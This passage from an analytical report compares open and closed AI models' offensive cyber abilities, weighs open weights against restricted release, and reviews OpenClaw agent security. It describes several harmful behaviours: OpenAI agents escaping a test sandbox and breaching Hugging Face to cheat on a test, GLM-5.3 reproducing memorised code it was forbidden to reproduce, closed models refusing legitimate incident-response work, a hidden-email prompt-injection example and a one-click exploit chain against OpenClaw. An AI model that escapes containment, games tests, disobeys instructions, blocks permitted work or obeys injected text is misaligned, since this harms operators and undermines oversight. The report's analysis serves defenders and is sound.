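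In Anthropic's results, GLM-5.3 was the open-weight model that came closest to the closed models. On ExploitBench, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic also used a private benchmark of 100 randomly chosen tasks that required taking full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware, and so did GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, according to Kumari.

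Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user opened a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, and combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

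### How much the gap between 50 and 56 means

GLM-5.3's success rate in Anthropic's test was 50/410, or 12.2%, and Mythos Preview's was 56/410, or 13.7%. The difference is about 1.5 percentage points.

Suppose the two models were equally good. The best estimate of their common success rate would be all successes divided by all attempts, 106/820, or 12.9%. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of the difference, meaning the size of a typical chance fluctuation, would be

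√(0.129 × 0.871 × (1/410 + 1/410)) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is smaller than that. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large in roughly half of all such comparisons, so the test gives no good reason to rank Mythos Preview above GLM-5.3.

The result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are equal either. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. With a 6-point lead, Mythos Preview would succeed about 1.5 times as often as GLM-5.3.

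Even that interval is too narrow for estimating how the models would do on other flaws. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, so 410 attempts means ten per flaw. A model's attempts on the same flaw will probably have similar results, so repeated attempts add less information than attempts on new flaws would. In the extreme case, where a model always succeeds or always fails on a given flaw, each model in effect has only 41 results. The same calculation then gives a standard error of 7.4 points and a margin of about 15 points either way.

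The truth probably lies between these extremes. Both models faced the same 41 flaws, which helps the comparison because an unusually hard flaw holds both of them back. A proper analysis would take the difference between the two models on each flaw and measure how much those differences vary, which requires the results for each flaw and not just the two totals. All 41 flaws also come from one program, so calculations on these data can't show much about attacks on other targets, such as a hospital's mail server.

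### Near parity and a four-month lag

Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly level with Mythos Preview, and CAISI found it about four months behind. These findings are largely consistent, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months later, in August.

By August the best closed models had improved, and Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5. Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 at 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). On ExploitGym, another test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks and Mythos 5 solved 247. The two were almost level only on CyberGym, at 84.5% and 83.8%. That benchmark tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, which is easier than building exploits for them. Even a lag as short as four months can therefore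 leave a large difference in performance.

The measures also differ. Anthropic measured the share of attempts that produced a complete exploit. ExploitBench scores like Z.ai's include partial progress, and according to its notes on GLM-5.3 at Hugging Face, Z.ai counted an achievement if the model reached it in any of three revisions of a task. CAISI estimated GLM-5.2's lag from several benchmarks combined. Even counts of full success on the same 41 flaws can seem to conflict. The leading closed models in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41 flaws, or 49%, while Mythos Preview built a full exploit in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts. The two figures may cover different models, time limits and ways of counting repeated attempts, so they should not be compared directly.

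The table gathers the lags. In the last row the lag follows from the release dates and is not Anthropic's own estimate.

| Test | Open-weight model | Result against closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
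| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's September assessment, per The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Behind leading American systems | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, per Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Close to Mythos Preview | About 4 months |

Epoch AI estimates GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months, which is longer than CAISI's estimate. The lag may be even longer on multi-stage attacks. According to Pogorelec, GPT-5.2 was the first model in which Irregular saw the kind of progress that GLM-5.3 made. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

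In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated much of that jump by August, at least in building exploits.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and, as Tom's Hardware points out, is considering a stock market listing, so its choice of comparison model deserves attention. The evidence fits both "close to Mythos Preview" and "far behind Mythos 5", but the first sounds more alarming. Others have confirmed the general finding. CAISI and Irregular also ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model they had tested for cyberattacks, and Z.ai reports a score near the one CAISI gave Mythos Preview. The exact count of 50 exploits, the browser attack and the $20.40 exploit still come only from Anthropic.

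### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders who respond to an intrusion and no defensive software. UK AISI / CAISI acknowledge that the designers built in a route to the goal and that setting off an alarm carries no penalty. A model can therefore scan every machine and try thousands of passwords. In a real company, a competent security team could notice this activity and remove the intruder at step 3. A real network may also contain no complete route from the first machine to the valuable data. These omissions make the scores a poor guide to attacks on well-defended targets, though they matter less for a small firm whose network nobody monitors at night.

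Tests on simulated networks also don't show why a model failed. When GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, it may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of its plan after hours of work. AISI says it can't tell which from its records. The distinction matters for forecasting because a better agent framework might fix the second problem.

Irregular's tests suggest that GLM-5.2's main weakness is completing long, multi-step attacks. On bounded technical tasks, it showed technical depth comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it was less reliable. In long scenarios, Irregular reports, it often finished the scouting or the first break-in but then failed to complete the remaining steps. A third suite asked for open-ended research on real targets, where GLM-5.2 did some useful partial work but solved nothing. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that tests of single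 tasks hide such failures. It builds each scenario from a map of possible routes that lists the prerequisites for each step.

Memory can inflate the scores too. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open source code. Code that the model recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, according to Pogorelec. A model that remembers the original file can more easily spot what has changed. Cutting off the internet doesn't help, because the memory is in the weights. When the testers explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce remembered code, it repeatedly did so. Irregular has seen closed models recall code from training too, so the problem casts more doubt on absolute scores than on the gap between open and closed models.

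Other limits of the tests make the models look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands. A criminal doesn't need a model that works entirely on its own. If a model stalls at step 11, a person with some experience may be able to get it past the obstacle, but the autonomous tests don't count that as a success. This is central to Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He thinks that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that agents that help with many tasks would make a larger difference. He describes attackers who check now and then on teams of agents as they work through the stages of a break-in. An open model that is somewhat worse than Mythos but runs privately could be more useful to these attackers than a better model they can't get.

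### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is little evidence of real attacks with open models. In August 2026 the security firm Dream attributed an attack on Taiwan's government to open source agents, Axios reported. But investigators usually have to infer an attacker's tools from network traffic and files left behind. An open framework can send its requests to a closed model, so evidence of the framework alone wouldn't show that the attackers used open weights. It also wouldn't show how much of the work the agents did without people.

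Better-documented cases involve closed models. Anthropic has described criminals and spies who used Claude for large parts of their operations, and Saxe cites these reports as a preview of what private open models would allow. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, although no attacker had ordered the intrusion. The Decoder cites this incident alongside Kimi K3's results as a sign of what such abilities mean outside a test. The Straits Times, by contrast, reports no evidence that any agent built on a Chinese model had escaped its operator's control, though at least 20 studies and evaluations documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by such agents.

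The known cases may reflect who can see misuse more than which models criminals prefer. Anthropic could find abuse of Claude on its own servers, but no developer has records from an attacker's machine running an open-weight model. A lack of documented attacks with open-weight models is therefore to be expected if such attacks are rare, and to some extent even if they are common but hidden.

Sceptics point to the quality of the exploits found in real attacks, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's records. Some told Axios in June that exploits made with AI were still not very good, and that attackers' skills lagged behind their ambitions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Two days earlier, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) had pointed out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models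 like Mythos. If so, a new open model adds less risk from skilled attackers than its test scores suggest, though people without those skills would gain more from it.

Both objections date from the week or so after the release of GLM-5.2, which had never produced a full exploit on ExploitBench. Two to three months later, GLM-5.3 produced 50. The sceptics' observation is still the best available evidence on attacks in early summer, but it can't show what attackers have done with GLM-5.3 since August.

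## Does open access help defenders more than attackers?

### The Hugging Face investigation

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents running on closed models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later confirmed that its own models had escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. Fortune (2026) reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's view that the agents were trying to cheat on that test by getting solutions that might be on Hugging Face's servers.

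Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. This let the agents run their own code on one of the company's machines. From there they stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. The company's alert system, which uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise, flagged the break-in.

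Staff then had to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, which included decoy activity. Hugging Face set up analysis agents to read the whole log and first ran them on Anthropic's Opus and Fable models through a commercial API. This meant sending the models large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the intruders' control servers. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

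The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. Analysis agents using the model rebuilt the timeline, listed the technical traces of the attack, worked out which credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data, including the credentials in it, never left the company's systems.

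The case is good evidence that refusals can block defenders at a bad moment. Self-hosting would have been useful even if no closed model had refused, since few companies would want to send a log full of stolen passwords to an outside provider.

The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence about how useful GLM-5.2 is compared with closed models. The security team had already contained the intrusion before it used GLM-5.2, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026). Hugging Face hasn't compared its results with what an unfiltered Opus would have produced. The company also has hardware and specialists that most victims lack. noze describes a program, colibri, that runs GLM-5.2 in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk, but it is slow, and Hugging Face needed speed.

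Another remedy is to vet defenders in advance. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* points to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which reserves the company's most cyber-capable models for approved users. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lifts certain safeguards for security professionals. Such approval might have spared Hugging Face the refusals, though the log would still have gone to Anthropic's servers. Although Hugging Face distributes open models and so has an interest in their reputation, it says the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders only to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves.

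### The argument for arming everyone

The general argument for openness is that attackers will get capable models whatever anyone does, so withholding the same models from the public mostly keeps them from people who obey the rules. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5. Even Anthropic, which restricts its strongest cyber models, predicted in May that many companies would soon have comparable ones. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models had arrived with GLM-5.3.

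This premise is convincing about the eventual outcome but tells us little about timing. Getting a model in August instead of April sets an attacker back four months, which matters if defenders have used that time to fix vulnerabilities.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by a large group of companies in July, argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to threats. Defenders also far outnumber attackers if you count everyone who maintains a program or runs a network. A closed provider can't vet all of them, but anyone can download open weights.

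Defenders can outnumber attackers and still fail, because a company has to close every important route into its network when an intruder needs only one. But a good fix protects every user who installs it from exploits for that flaw. Having many defenders therefore helps most when they share what they find and users install the fixes.

The last step is the signatories' claim that open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities. How many each team finds depends on its model, and open models often find fewer than closed ones. The security company Semgrep tested models on a common flaw in web applications that lets a user open somebody else's records by changing an identifier. Claude Opus 5 found 58.8% of the real flaws, Kimi K3 24.4% and GLM-5.2 16.0%, according to Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*. GLM-5.2 raised fewer false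 alarms than Opus 5 and cost 23 cents per confirmed flaw, compared with 44 cents for Opus 5. A team with little money might reasonably prefer GLM-5.2, even though it would miss about five in six flaws of this kind.

Having more people search for flaws also helps less if they all search in the same place. Clemens Lang, who works at the software company Red Hat, advised other maintainers to assume that any language model will give similar results to different people who ask similar questions. Lang (2026), *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, concludes that flaws found this way should count as already public. If he is right, a hundred teams with the same open model will find far fewer than a hundred times as many flaws as one team. His point also supports openness, because a project that never runs such a model on its own code should expect that somebody else will.

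### Patching code and patching weights

The signatories of the July letter cite the history of open source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. The comparison with AI holds for part of the problem.

Anthropic's models found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open source cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to the public record, the flaw is at line 733 of the file sha.c, where the program can read beyond the memory set aside for it. Anyone can open the file, see the mistake and check whether a proposed fix removes it. Once the maintainers publish the fix, every user can install it without changing anything else.

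Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets GLM-5.3 to help with a break-in. Because the weights are public, other people can reproduce and study the finding, which is an advantage of openness. But the developer has to fix the weakness by training the model further, rather than by correcting a line of code, and then test samples of its behaviour to see whether the weakness is gone and whether the model lost anything useful. Even then, a different wording of the prompt may still work.

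Old copies of both software and AI models stay in use, and many servers run software that is years out of date. But a bank with an old copy of wolfSSL has a strong reason to update, because the flaw endangers the bank, whereas a criminal with an old copy of GLM-5.3 will keep it because its refusals are weak. The signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The comparison with software holds better for agent hijacking, which harms the operator and so gives her a reason to update.

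The appeal to open source also conflates inspecting a model with using the model to inspect ordinary software. Most of the gains that defenders report come from using models to inspect software. That requires broad access to a capable model, which a closed model on general sale can provide. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after the company launched a code-scanning tool. Open weights add independence from the provider's filters and prices, which Hugging Face needed in July.

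### Amodei's reply and the case of biology

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter in a statement Anthropic published in late July. He agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control, calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says Anthropic has never sought a ban. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases.

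His main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Software defences are much easier to distribute, because a maintainer can copy a finished patch to a million machines in minutes at almost no cost. A virus spreads by itself, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it.

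People who favour openness can answer that closed models are dangerous too. The July signatories say that attackers can breach them, customers can misuse them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They add that having only a few closed providers makes everyone depend on a few points of failure. These risks make closed models look less safe than their owners suggest, but they don't show that publishing is safer. If a thief posts stolen weights online, the weights become public, just as they would in an open release.

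The danger in biology comes from specific knowledge, which developers may be able to keep out of a model by filtering its training data. Defenders of computer networks would lose almost nothing by using a model without that knowledge. Amodei himself mentions modular training as a promising approach of this kind.

It is also unclear how much current open models would help anyone make a weapon, because CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 didn't score accuracy. Amodei worries about sufficiently capable models and says that testing before release should settle such questions. He wants the tests to be mandatory for all such models, open and closed, and admits that they would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks this is possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

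Like Anthropic, the signatories have money at stake, since they include companies that host open models or sell the chips they run on. Amodei's argument is strong for biology, where one successful attack could do enormous harm that no patch can fix. It applies poorly to computer security, where the balance between attackers and defenders depends largely on how fast people fix the vulnerabilities that models find. Figures are available on how fast that happens.

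### Project Glasswing and who was left out

To help defenders, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 through Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. It did not release the model to the public. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

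Project Glasswing's first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Help Net Security, *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*). On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, subject to entry conditions (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), bringing the total to roughly 200.

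Starting with the largest vendors makes sense, because a repair to Windows or a widely used cloud service reaches far more people than the same effort spent at a regional hospital. But the hospital also has its own programs and settings, and perhaps a booking system that a local firm wrote years ago, and no vendor in Glasswing will look at those. Small security firms and most public bodies were in the same position. They could use Anthropic's weaker public models, but the usual safeguards applied to any organization Anthropic had not approved.

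Z.ai made this complaint central to its launch of GLM-5.3. It argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to developers of open source software and smaller security teams, not controlled by a few closed providers. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai also announced an "Open Source Shield", under which it would audit selected projects and provide the model for defensive work.

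### Counting what was fixed

Z.ai cites a public register, *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), as evidence of what its approach can do. In mid-August 2026 the register listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open source projects, including 107 of critical severity and 990 of high severity. The oldest vulnerability dates from 1981. Z.ai says this is the total after experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

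Outsiders could check very little of this at the time because Z.ai had made only 53 of the findings public. It kept the other 2,383 confidential, which is normal while maintainers work on repairs. The ledger's overview doesn't include the number of fixes or what GLM-5.3 contributed. noze found that one Chinese security firm, Clouditera, had submitted 1,364 of the findings (56%), and that two university laboratories and another firm had submitted most of the rest. noze interprets the total as the output of a joint disclosure programme, not of a single model.

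The ledger already stood at 2,436 when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, eleven days before it published the weights. Z.ai had done the work with selected security teams in China. The figure is therefore good evidence of what organised experts can find, but, like Glasswing's 10,000, it did not result from open access. Nobody has yet published a comparable count of flaws that small teams found and fixed with the downloaded weights.

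Anthropic publishes more about what became of its findings, though mainly for the open source projects that it scans itself. Its dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws found by its models as of 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to 680 projects, including 3,225 without outside review, and maintainers had published fixes for 629 flaws. The table also includes figures from *Issues found*, where the security company Trail of Bits tracks its own search for bugs in 70 open source codebases.

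| Programme | Findings reported or listed | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open source scans (2 November) | 5,087 reported | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed, some not yet reported | 629 |
| Trail of Bits (August) | 2,036 reported | 1,357 | 466 |
| Z.ai's ledger (August) | 2,436 listed | Expert review, per Z.ai; 53 public | No count in the overview |

In the spring, the security writer Bruce Schneier had objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch, that something about the data looked wrong to him, and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. At that point, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to open source projects. Anthropic had already responded to part of this criticism, saying that most reports were still within the 90 days that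 maintainers normally get, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded.

Five months later the share was 12%. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the later one covers all severities and new reports keep arriving, but a lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic has become somewhat less secretive. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of the details of each finding, so outsiders can check that the full account matches when the finding becomes public. The 10,000 flaws that partners found in their own products remain much harder to verify.

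False alarms used to be the main obstacle. According to noze, an open-ended search in the paper that introduced the CyberGym benchmark produced 759 crashes, which people had to sort through to confirm nine new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, with a confirmation rate of 94%, instead has more real flaws than people can review, report and repair. Giving more people a model that finds flaws will lengthen that backlog unless it also brings in more people or models to fix them.

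### A worked example of the head start

A simple calculation shows what a restricted release can buy. Suppose that a closed model goes to defenders alone, that an open model matches it after L months, and that each month a share p of the systems still exposed get a patch. After one month the exposed share is 1 − p. After two it is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on, so that when attackers get the open model the exposed share is

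(1 − p)^L.

We can use four and seven months for L, the two ends of AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills. The actual head start from Glasswing was a little over four and a half months, if it ended when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

The monthly patching rate has to be estimated, because the dashboard doesn't give the average time since a flaw was reported. Maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws (12.4%), leaving 87.6% unfixed. If the average time was three months, then (1 − p)^3 = 0.876, where p is the share of unfixed flaws that maintainers fix each month, and p is about 4.3%. On the same assumption, Trail of Bits' figures of 466 fixes for 2,036 reports give 8.3% a month.

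| Patching rate | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% a month (from Anthropic's figures) | 84% | 73% |
| 8.3% a month (from Trail of Bits' figures) | 71% | 55% |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, and they are sensitive to the assumed waiting time. If the average report in Anthropic's data was only a month old, the rate would be 12.4% a month and the exposed shares would fall to 59% and 40%. Some reports were false alarms or duplicates that will never get a patch, which makes the true rate higher than the calculated one. There is probably a larger error in the other direction, because the data count a vulnerability as patched once maintainers publish a fix, and Anthropic warns that this doesn't mean users have installed it. The formula also assumes that the open model can find and exploit everything the closed one found, which the tests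 of GLM-5.3 suggest is only partly true.

Even with generous allowances, most systems in the example are exposed after four months at either rate in the table. Delaying the open model by three more months would protect about ten more systems in every hundred at the slower rate. Doubling the patching rate would protect slightly more than that by month four, with the open model released on the same date.

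If a developer publishes the weights at once, attackers have the model while nearly every system is still exposed. According to the formula, the release can make up for that only if it leads defenders to patch much faster. Giving many more teams access might speed up patching, particularly where a company is repairing its own code and doesn't have to wait for a volunteer. None of the published figures shows this happening yet, and maintainers of popular projects already struggle with the reports they get.

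Defenders might gain more by using models to write fixes as well as find flaws. Trail of Bits links proposed code changes to bugs on its list, which may be one reason its fixes have gone in faster. Stanley (2026), a maintainer writing in the same mailing-list thread as Lang, agrees with another participant that anyone who publicises a flaw found with AI should at least have the AI draft a possible patch.

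## How safe are openly maintained agent frameworks and their add-ons?

Like other software, agent frameworks have flaws that somebody has to find and fix. These flaws can do more damage than most, because a framework holds the operator's passwords and access keys, takes in text written by strangers and carries out commands. The model only produces text, so if it writes a command to delete a folder, the framework's rules determine whether that command runs.

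OpenClaw, an open source personal agent, is a single piece of software that takes its operator's messages from an app such as Telegram or WhatsApp, sends them to a model and can run the commands the model returns. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the steps. An adapter for the messaging app checks whether the sender is on a list of allowed people and passes the message to a central program, the gateway. Another component assembles the model's input, which includes the earlier conversation and the instructions of any installed skills. The model, which can be open or closed, replies with a command. A process on the operator's machine checks the command against a list of permitted ones and runs it, either in a sealed-off environment called a container or directly on the machine with full access to its files.

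### Agent hijacking

Suppose the operator asks her agent to find a conference invitation, and an attacker has sent her an email titled "Conference programme". The email also contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to find password-reset messages and forward them to a certain address. The framework adds the whole email to the model's input alongside her request, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish her instructions from the attacker's. It may therefore produce a command to forward the messages. The framework's command filter can't help much, because she allows the agent to forward mail.

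The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers the rule of thumb that an agent is open to this kind of theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The agent in the example has all three. If it could write only to its operator, the hidden line might still fool the model, but the attacker would not receive the messages by email. The rule covers only data theft, so an agent that passes it can still do other harm, such as deleting files or booking the wrong flight.

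Models differ in how easily such text misleads them. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on GLM-5.2, and all of them failed. The testers set four malicious tasks and delivered the attacks through email, calendar events and documents. For each combination of model, task and delivery route, they picked the attack that worked best on practice cases and then used it on new ones, as a careful attacker would.

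Attacks tailored to each model succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the closed American models. But the test covered only one task and one attack route, with five runs. The American models also had their developers' outside protections on, while GLM-5.2 had none, so the gap may come from the protections rather than the models. CAISI ran the models in a simple standard framework, so the results can't show how GLM-5.2 would behave inside OpenClaw, which has more tools and more ways for a stranger's text to get in.

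Tailored attacks are a particular concern for open-weight models, because an attacker can download the model and test thousands of hidden messages on his own machine until one works, then send only that one. With a closed model, he has to test the messages on the developer's servers, where someone may notice.

### How fast OpenClaw spread

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the agent in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot after Anthropic objected to the name, and then OpenClaw on 29 January 2026. According to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), it received more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in five days. Stars are bookmarks, so they don't show how many people installed the program.

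OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Many operators instead expose it directly to the public internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 reachable installations on 31 January, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most of them still required an access token to use, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*.

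Later counts of exposed OpenClaw installations are higher and harder to compare. The security firm Bitsight observed more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, according to Cruz in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the firm found more than 40,000 in its first 24 hours of scanning and flagged 35.4% of the installations it observed as vulnerable. Constantinescu (2026) reports in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the figure had passed 135,000 by 12 February.

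An article on longform.social compares that peak with a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%. The comparison is shaky because the two numbers come from different companies. Censys's January search looked for particular page titles and would have missed a control page with any other title. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of about 500,000 reachable installations, more than 15,000 of them open to takeover through known flaws. That would be roughly 3%, far below SecurityScorecard's share in February. Operators may have updated, or the larger count may have included more harmless installations. The safest conclusion is that tens of thousands of people exposed their agents within two weeks of the program becoming popular.

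### Serious flaws and how quickly they were fixed

An installation that scanners cannot detect may still be open to attack. The best-known OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-25253, let a web page take over an agent that accepted connections only from its own machine. In *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the security company depthfirst explains how it built the attack.

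The victim clicks a link to the attacker's page, which opens OpenClaw's control page in the background using a URL that names the attacker's server as the gateway. The control page immediately connects to that server and sends it the victim's access token. The attacker's page then uses the victim's browser to connect to the copy of OpenClaw on the victim's machine, which doesn't check which website the connection comes from. Because the stolen token carries administrator rights, the attacker can turn off the prompts that ask for approval of dangerous commands, move execution out of the container and run any command. The attack takes milliseconds and requires nothing from the victim after the click.

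The project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. Since version 2026.1.29, the control page has prompted the user to confirm a new gateway address. Techzine dates that release to 29 January and The Hacker News (2026) to 30 January. Operators therefore had two or three days to update before depthfirst published its full account, including how to exploit the flaw, on 1 February. depthfirst says the team fixed the flaw quickly but doesn't say when it reported the flaw to them.

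The same release fixed two other serious flaws, one in the Mac app and one that let commands escape from the container. But most of the installations that scanners could identify were running older versions, according to Techzine.

Oasis Security found another way for any website to take control of a developer's agent. The attack required no add-on, and the developer only had to visit the site. The OpenClaw team rated the flaw high severity and shipped a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. By comparison, many of the maintainers who receive bug reports from Anthropic and Trail of Bits have taken months.

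These cases are a small part of the record. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) puts the number at 602 by 15 May. It identifies the code change that fixed the flaw for 472 of the 602. Some of the other 130 may also have fixes that the databases don't link to. The table sorts the first 470 by the part of OpenClaw they concern.

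| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks access tokens | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging adapters | Receive messages and check who sent them | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command filter | Compares commands with the permitted ones | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Passes the model's commands to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | Separates commands from the rest of the machine | 39 | 8.3% |
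| Plugins and skills | Installs and loads add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's input | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | | 6 | 1.3% |

Most of these are ordinary mistakes about whom or what to trust. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, each user has a permanent ID and a display name that they can change at will. OpenClaw's adapter accepted either as identification. If an operator allowed messages from "alice", any user could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. The developers even had an automated test confirming that matching by name worked. Suwansathit and colleagues found the same error behind 13 advisories on different messaging platforms, because each adapter's developer had handled identity checks separately. They argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13.

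The command filter had a different weakness. It checked a command's text, but the same command can be written in many ways, for example by splitting it over two lines or abbreviating an option. Attackers could therefore write a forbidden command in a form that the filter allowed.

Hijacking could be a serious problem even though only 11 advisories concern the text the model reads. An advisory records a mistake that a programmer can correct, such as copying the name of a chat channel into the model's standing instructions. But if the model obeys a line in an email that the operator asked it to read, there may be no faulty code to report.

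### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public registry where people share skills for OpenClaw. The model gives a skill's written instructions the same weight as the operator's own, so installing a stranger's skill is a little like letting the stranger give the agent instructions in the operator's name.

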